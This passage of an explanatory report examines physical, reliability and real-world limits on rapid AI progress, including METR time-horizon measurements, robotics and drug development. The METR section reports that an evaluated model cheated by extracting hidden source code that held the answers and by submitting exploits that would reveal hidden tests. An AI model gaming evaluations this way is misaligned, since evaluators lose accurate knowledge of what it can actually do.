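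Min then extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting nearly all the benefit from that text would take about 214 passes and 340 million updates, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Using eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times faster, reducing the time to about six years, but dividing the model further would not speed it up any more.

This run would use only about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Sequential steps can therefore become a problem at compute levels far below the latency wall. Min calls the example illustrative because the experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens. No developer would wait 22 years. To finish sooner, a company could use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model, or generate synthetic data, which many chips can produce at the same time.

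### The minimum energy of computation

Physics also limits how much computation can be done with a given amount of energy. Erasing a bit merges two possible states into one, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

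An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, and draws about 1,400 watts in a data centre. That is 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, some 240 million times Landauer's figure for erasing one bit. But one arithmetic operation erases several bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that each operation erases about ten. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and leaves eight, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. On that basis the minimum is 3 × 10^-20 joules per FLOP, and the H100 uses about 20 million times as much.

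In this comparison, the H100's figure includes the energy used to move data and remove heat, whereas Landauer's minimum covers only erasing bits very slowly. A practical chip has to switch quickly and almost never make a mistake, which takes far more energy, so engineers may never get close to the limit. But the limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computing, which would avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has yet built a competitive reversible AI chip.

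### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 FLOP per second, half the peak speed of an H100 chip on a seventieth of the power. The brain would then be about 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip. This ratio is very uncertain, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity counts as useful computation.

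Comparing energy use avoids that problem. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, about 45,000 times as much. The gap is much smaller after training. If one H100 supports ten AI workers, as in the earlier example, each needs 140 watts, seven times as much as a brain. Most of the brain's advantage is therefore in learning, though a company can spread the energy used in training over millions of copies of the model.

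The brain learns much more efficiently than today's models, so physics allows such efficiency, but engineers may not be able to reproduce it soon, or in silicon.

### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. They measured improvement in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. They described their methods as rough.

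| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | 10^13-fold (range 10^9 to 10^17) |
| Chip technology of the present kind | 200-fold |
| Chip technology up to Landauer's limit | About 3 million-fold, including the 200 |
| Chip production using energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold |
| Chip production using all the Sun's energy | A further billion-fold |

Improvements in software and chip technology together would multiply effective compute by about 10^19. Producing more chips as well would raise that multiplier to 10^24 with energy captured on Earth, or 10^33 with all the Sun's output.

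The software estimate starts from a guess that GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times as much as human learning. This guess now looks much too high. Even a million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would supply about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If GPT-6 used no more than that, it used at most about 3,000 times as much as human learning, which would lower the central software estimate from 10^13 to between 10^11 and 10^12.

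The rest of the software estimate is weaker. Davidson and colleagues add another factor of 10^4 to 10^12 because the brain is not the most efficient possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they have to communicate through language, and evolution searched blindly. These are good reasons to expect that software could learn more efficiently than the brain, but they don't establish how much more, and the central estimate is just the middle of a range that spans a factor of 100 million.

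The estimate for chip technology may be too low. It assumes that today's chips do 10^13 FLOP per joule, about seven times the H100 figure above, so the gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit could be larger.

To estimate the limit on production, Davidson and colleagues multiply a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy capture from solar power on Earth. They put AI's share at 0.1–0.3% when they wrote, but it is now probably near 1%, so part of the hundredfold increase has already happened. The 3,000-fold increase is physically possible but extreme. Even if it applied only to electricity, it would require converting more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to cover about half the planet, including the oceans. The estimates deliberately leave out human constraints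 such as regulation, and a realistic limit on production would be far lower.

### The next few years

None of these ceilings is likely to stop AI progress before 2030. Epoch considered a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by then. With the old batch size of 4 million and 120 layers, latency would make that run take at least ten days, but with batches of 100 million, the minimum falls to about ten hours. A run at the original latency wall would need about 8 quadrillion tokens, 20 times the effective stock of public human text. It would also be unaffordable, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run a twentieth as large would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

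The efficiency threshold could matter sooner. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's scale, they will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2028. Larger batches and faster links have probably raised the threshold well above that for three-month runs. But halving a run's length cuts the threshold to a quarter, so a company that wanted a new large model every week could reach it at today's scale.

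Energy efficiency has more room to improve, by up to 200-fold with present chip technology. At the recent pace of 40% a year, reaching that limit would take about 16 years. AI that sped up chip research could make that happen much sooner, though factories would still have to make the new chips.

If the software estimate is right, the compute needed for a given capability could halve about 43 times, far more than the five to ten halvings in the worked case from *AI 2027*. If the pace rose from one halving a year to 100, all 43 would take about five months, so physics would not prevent a large software explosion. However, this does not show that research can move that fast. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

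## Reliability and judgement on long tasks

To do research without supervision, a model has to finish a long job without making a mistake that ruins the work. It also has to choose well when no test can show whether a choice was right. METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on long jobs, but they come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

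An AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that gives the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 0.8. METR repeats this for each leading model and plots the horizons against release dates to find how fast the horizons double.

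The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long a model runs. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models could solve almost all of it. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

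For the 20 November update, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is close to the 109 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024 on its original tasks. METR's January estimate for the same period was 89 days on the enlarged set, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Growth therefore sped up some time ago and has roughly kept that pace, with no sign of levelling off.

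The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

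Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Measuring how long people actually take is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

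Estimates of a single model's horizon can be very uncertain. METR first estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 50 hours by September, well above the 27 that METR reported in November. This gap does not necessarily mean that progress slowed, because the earlier figure may have been too high and METR had changed the tasks. Because of that change, results from the two sets of tasks should not be joined into one curve.

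Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November measurement is close to the January forecast.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 models without assuming that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and early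 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Time horizons probably overstate how much models improved in those years, but this can't explain the growth since then.

Cheating is a newer problem for the measurements. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

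### What the time horizon leaves out

METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the project would usually finish sooner, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace 27 hours of that employee's work. Employees also keep learning about a project as they work, which a deployed model normally cannot do.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

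### How errors accumulate

Small risks add up over a long job. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of going right and any mistake ruins the job, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of this model for AI, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumed that a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. The chance of success then halves each time the task becomes longer by H:

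P = 2^(−t/H)

Solving for t gives the longest task that a model can complete at any required success rate:

t = H × log2(1/P)

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The same model would complete a 40-hour week of work 36% of the time, and a month of work about 1% of the time.

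In this model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so accumulating errors do not set a fixed limit on task length. A 27-hour horizon corresponds to about a 2.5% chance of a fatal mistake for each hour the task would take a human. Cutting that chance to 0.25% would raise the horizon to 270 hours. An AI system could achieve the same by noticing and repairing nine in ten mistakes that would otherwise be fatal.

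METR's published 80% horizons are much shorter than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for GPT-5, and the table also includes an older model and a newer one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant failure | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
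| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes |

If a model fails at a constant rate during a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it was only about a tenth. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours, compared with 8.7 hours under a constant failure rate.

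The main reason is probably that failure depends more on the particular task than on the time spent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were equally likely at every moment, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3–7% of these tasks. The flat stretch that Fithian found may also distort some of the 80% horizons, because a small change in ability there changes the horizon a lot.

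This limits how much a user can gain by retrying. If attempts failed independently half the time, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. But if a model can never do a third of the tasks, it can't succeed on more than 67% of them, however often it tries.

The same pattern makes success on very long tasks more likely than Ord's model implies. METR's curve, fitted to the two horizons for Opus 4.6, gives the model about a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task, whereas Ord's constant failure rate gives 6%. METR has 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

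Unattended work may need a success rate of 99%, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 99% of the time. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while Ord's model gives about ten minutes.

METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that continues, the tenfold gap amounts to a delay of about a year, because 3.3 doublings at 3.6 months each take 12 months. If 99% horizons also grow at that rate, they would lag 50% horizons by just under two years in Ord's model and by more than three years on METR's curve. An intelligence explosion that depended on nearly flawless unattended work could therefore start years later than the 50% trend suggests.

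### Why quick, accurate checks matter

Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can score attempts quickly and accurately. Suppose each round of training has to wait for the scores from the last. If scoring takes ten minutes, 100 days allows 14,400 rounds, ignoring the time the attempts take. If scoring takes a week, as it might when the task is choosing an experiment, 100 days allows only 14. Running more attempts at once would make each round more informative but would not shorten the wait.

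Inaccurate scores also slow learning. Suppose that a grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure and is wrong at random a fraction e of the time. The average difference in score between a better approach and a worse one shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of attempts needed to detect the difference therefore grows by about:

1 / (1 − 2e)²

Training with a grader that is wrong at random a quarter of the time takes four times as many attempts as training with an accurate one, and a grader that is wrong 45% of the time requires 100 times as many. Systematic mistakes are worse, because extra attempts don't average them out and the model learns to exploit the grader. Long tasks are harder still, because one score at the end may have to guide thousands of separate actions.

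Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Developers have not focused on that kind of work in reinforcement learning, but Epoch also had too little earlier data to detect a modest change.

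### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November update also included work that a computer can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR researchers rated the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These statements don't fit together perfectly, but the best designs seem to have come close to METR's standard without being good enough to adopt.

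Another task uses a collection called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation to test whether a model can recognise a good philosophical argument. Todd (2026) explains in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that the non-profit Redwood Research assembled more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts scored each argument, and a model's result depends on how closely its scores match theirs. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used the same collection.

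Models are still worse than people at judging arguments, but they have improved steadily. Todd calculates that they will match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. That would be a narrower achievement than it sounds, because recognising a good argument is easier than inventing one, and the experts' scores provide an answer key, which a new research question doesn't have.

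METR has also seen poor judgement in work closer to AI research. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. But the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

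Claude Mythos 5.2 improved on Claude Fable 5.1 mainly in tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's 2026 evaluation judged it substantially better at such tasks, based largely on a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it formed this view before completing its more detailed study of Anthropic.

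### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a wider range of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as 3D models, animated videos, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI system receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. People then decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

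In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People judge the results, so this is good evidence that rapid progress extends beyond work that a computer can score.

Mazeika and colleagues also studied why the 2025 systems failed. Nearly half of the rejected projects were of poor quality, with faults such as childish drawings or robotic voices. More than a third were incomplete or malformed, with missing parts or videos that stopped too early. Others contained corrupt files or mismatched images of the same building, and some projects had more than one fault. Better software skills should fix missing or corrupt files fairly easily. Poor quality may last longer, because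 fixing it requires a system to detect that its own work isn't good enough. The projects that Fable 5.2 still fails may have a different mix of faults.

A 41% success rate can already save a customer money, depending on the cost of checking. Suppose that checking a result takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the job by hand, and that AI succeeds with probability p. A customer who checks every result and redoes the failures spends, on average:

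c + (1 − p)

If the customer checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, AI saves time only when c, the checking time as a fraction of the time the work takes by hand, is smaller than p, the AI's success rate. With a success rate of 41.3%, the customer saves 31% of the time if checking takes a tenth as long as the work, but loses 9% if it takes half as long. Code with good tests is quick to check, but an expert can take nearly as long to assess a research plan as to write one, so AI has to be very reliable to save time on that kind of work.

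### Reliability inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure their models on employees' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. The forecast horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

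These ratios exaggerate the gap between METR's own measurements and real work. They imply 80% horizons of six to nine hours on METR's scale, but Naam took those horizons from extrapolations of METR's results that used a different capability score. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 2.6 hours at 80%, which is still ten times OpenAI's figure and 17 times Google's.

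Impossible requests could explain part of the remaining gap, an objection that Naam also considers. Some requests may be contradictory or depend on facts that the employee never mentioned. Take a model with a 27-hour horizon under Ord's constant-failure assumption, and suppose that a certain share of requests is impossible however short they are:

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
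|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 15% | 21 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 19.5% | 19 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | 18 hours or less | None |

An 80% horizon of a few minutes can mean that about one in five requests fails regardless of length, even if the model does well on much longer jobs. Whether that limits AI research depends on why the requests fail. The model is no worse than people if they fail at the same requests, but it lacks an important skill for the job if an employee would have known what information was missing or asked for it.

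### Which weaknesses are shrinking

Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a skill with AI not improving at it. For example, GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd thinks tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods also work on vaguer tasks but take longer. Todd adds that skills learned on checkable work partly carry over. If current trends continue for four more years, Todd expects AI to be superhuman at many tasks that are hard to check.

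The evidence supports this for work that experts can grade within hours or days. Failure rates on long software tasks, freelance projects and legal work are falling fast enough that these failures look like delays of perhaps one to three years. AI has also quickly become better at choosing research experiments. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be progressing more slowly than average.

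Other weaknesses have no trend that anyone can extrapolate with confidence. METR's ratings of evaluation design rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar, but there is no scale to show how much harder the next step will be. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that work requiring judgement is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Nobody has a comparable series for a 99% success rate, or for choices such as a multi-year research direction, whose results take years to appear.

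According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The companies' internal data cover too short a period to show whether this difference will persist. If it does, checkable tests will increasingly overstate how much research AI can do unattended. Cheating could widen the gap between test scores and ability, because a model that finds the hidden answers scores well without learning to do the work.

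## Robots, laboratories and firms

In a data centre, an AI company can run thousands of attempts at a programming task at once and learn from the results within minutes. Work outside the data centre takes longer, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Robots have to move real objects, cells take days to grow, and patients take weeks or years to recover. AI research happens mostly on computers, so these delays are a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion itself than to the claim that it would quickly change the wider world.

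### How robots learn

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence built one. The company started with Google's Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images, and added an 860-million-parameter network to generate movements. Each training example records the camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction, and what the robot did next. The model learns to predict the next short sequence of movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

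The best training examples usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Every hour of this data takes at least an hour of a skilled person's time and an hour on a robot. Ai and colleagues therefore added the robots' own attempts, including failures, and videos of people doing chores. Mixing these sources without labels would teach the model an average of different techniques. If half the examples go around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the cup. The team labelled the examples by speed, quality and mistakes so that an operator can ask for fast, high-quality work.

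Robot data is still scarce. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of movement recorded in the real world. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 1.7 billion hours to read them, about 17,000 times the length of the robot recordings. This comparison is rough because an hour of video holds far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

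### What simulation and video can replace

Simulation works well for teaching a robot to control its own body. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a whole-body controller trained entirely in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Even if each ran at real-time speed, one hour would provide 200,000 hours of practice, twice Xiaomi's collection. Engineers randomly vary conditions such as friction and weight so that the real world resembles one more variation. This works because the physics of a robot's joints is well understood. Cloth, liquids and small parts that rub against each other are much harder to simulate accurately, and household work often involves them.

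Video of people is easier to collect than robot data, but it shows human hands rather than robot ones and doesn't record how hard they grip. It still seems to be enough for some skills. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered real-world spaces from first-person human video alone. Video can also replace text as a way to give a robot instructions. In *Zero-WAM* (2026), a model shown a video of a person doing the task succeeded 47% of the time on seven unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 17% for a rival model given text. Some of that gain came from a better-balanced set of robot training data.

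Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and receives 55 minutes of new video every second, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. The Chinese news service 腾讯科技 puts the rate at 35 minutes in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At those rates, Figure collects 50,000 to 80,000 hours a day, which is at least half the size of Xiaomi's entire dataset. At a constant rate, it would still need 60 to 90 years to reach 1.7 billion hours. Robots may need far less, since they can get their general knowledge from models trained on text and images.

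### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Figure published a test of this approach in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned these chores elsewhere and had not trained in the test homes or with the objects there. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the human video.

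A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), reports 237 successes in 420 trials, which implies a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. If the three chores were equally difficult and their results were independent, a robot would complete all three in a home 18% of the time.

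The jump from 9% to 56% shows that pretraining matters a great deal, but not that human video is six times better than the usual starting point. 腾讯科技 explains that the weaker model started from random parameters, whereas Figure's previous model had started from one already trained on images and text. A more useful result is that, with half as much task-specific data, the new model did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the previous one had at a single site where it had trained.

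The robots were also slow at delicate work. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, timed Figure's demonstration videos in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes. A person taking 15 seconds per towel would finish in one minute.

Smaller tests give similar success rates, even after training on the task. In *HEIR* (2026), freely available models mostly failed in natural household scenes before further training. After it, three models succeeded in 37%, 60% and 68% of attempts to pick up objects and put them elsewhere. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven real-robot tasks and found average success rates of 36%, 51% and 74%. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model came last in both comparisons, with 37% and 36%.

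Its successor, the model that Ai and colleagues describe, adapts better. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the model folded T-shirts on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives a success rate of 80%, which matched that of expert operators on their first try with the same arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience of teleoperation. However, when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model did only part of the job until a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company could train the model to generate the instructions itself.

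Customers still have to adapt these models to each application. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their data and train a version for their own robots. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company had no revenue in October 2026, when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion.

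### Language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models can also direct robots, so progress in data centres carries over to some physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in new scenes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts onto a moving cart. The models could work out what to do but could not reliably handle awkward objects. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine.

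*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by giving GPT-6 Astra a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system cleaned a kitchen it had never seen and fetched medicine from a place it remembered, with no training in that room. If this approach works widely, robots will improve whenever language models do, but only at tasks for which someone has built the skills.

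AI models may be less safe when they do physical work than when they work in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so such mistakes should be rarer in ordinary use, but a household would tolerate very few.

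### Factories and the supply of robots

Factories are easier for robots than homes because engineers can arrange the work around the robot. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025, Figure's earlier robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network for the robot. Salvador also cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Most of them repeat fixed routines.

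Growing at 9% a year, the number of industrial robots doubles in about eight years, while sales of AI computing power double in nine months. Better software can improve existing robots overnight, but automating most human work would require machines that nobody has built yet. If manufacturers made a million capable humanoids in one year and doubled production each year after that, they would need almost seven years to make 100 million.

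Past forecasts give reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Both were wrong, but neither forecaster could point to a robot that did half of its assigned chores in strangers' homes. Robots still lack skills, but data and better models now seem able to shorten that delay. Even if robots gained those skills tomorrow, building the machines would take years.

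### From a molecule to an approved drug

Medicine shows how little can be gained by speeding up only the thinking. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend two years choosing a biological target and designing a molecule, and a year testing its safety in cells and animals. Trials in people take six years, starting with a few volunteers to check safety and dose, then moving to patients, and ending with a large comparison against a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator takes a year to review the results. By Amdahl's law, the effect of faster design is small:

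| Change | Time to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Design is instant | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Trials also take half as long | 5 years | 2 |
| Animal tests and review also take half as long | 4 years | 2.5 |

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, is an example of fast design. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule, and had chosen its candidate within about 18 months, by early 2021. Results from a trial in 71 patients came out in mid-2025, more than four years later, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Most of the time went on safety tests, earlier trials, finding patients and analysing data. Better organisation could shorten some of these steps, because biology didn't determine the length of every one.

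Pfizer's COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir, sold in combination as Paxlovid, was developed much faster. Pfizer first made the molecule in July 2020, American regulators authorised emergency use in December 2021, and full approval followed in May 2023. Pfizer's earlier work on a related virus gave it a head start. It also had plenty of patients, and could see within 28 days whether they had gone to hospital or died. Researchers need longer to see whether a drug slows dementia, however many trials they run at once.

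Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could still fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Part of the argument is that trials are slow because many drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a trial a quarter as large. Greater effectiveness doesn't help much with detecting rare side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

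The table also omits the number of drugs in development. If AI proposes ten times as many good candidates and there is money to test them all, ten times as many drugs could reach patients each year, even if each still takes eight years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so choosing better candidates and raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new drugs without any extra trials. The slow steps in medicine therefore delay the benefits of AI by years but limit their eventual size much less.

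### Laboratories and untested ideas

Automated laboratories aim to speed up experiments by using robots to mix materials, run tests and pass the results to software that chooses the next experiment. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. But the robots had sped up making compounds more than checking them. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the system had misidentified many of its products and discovered no new materials.

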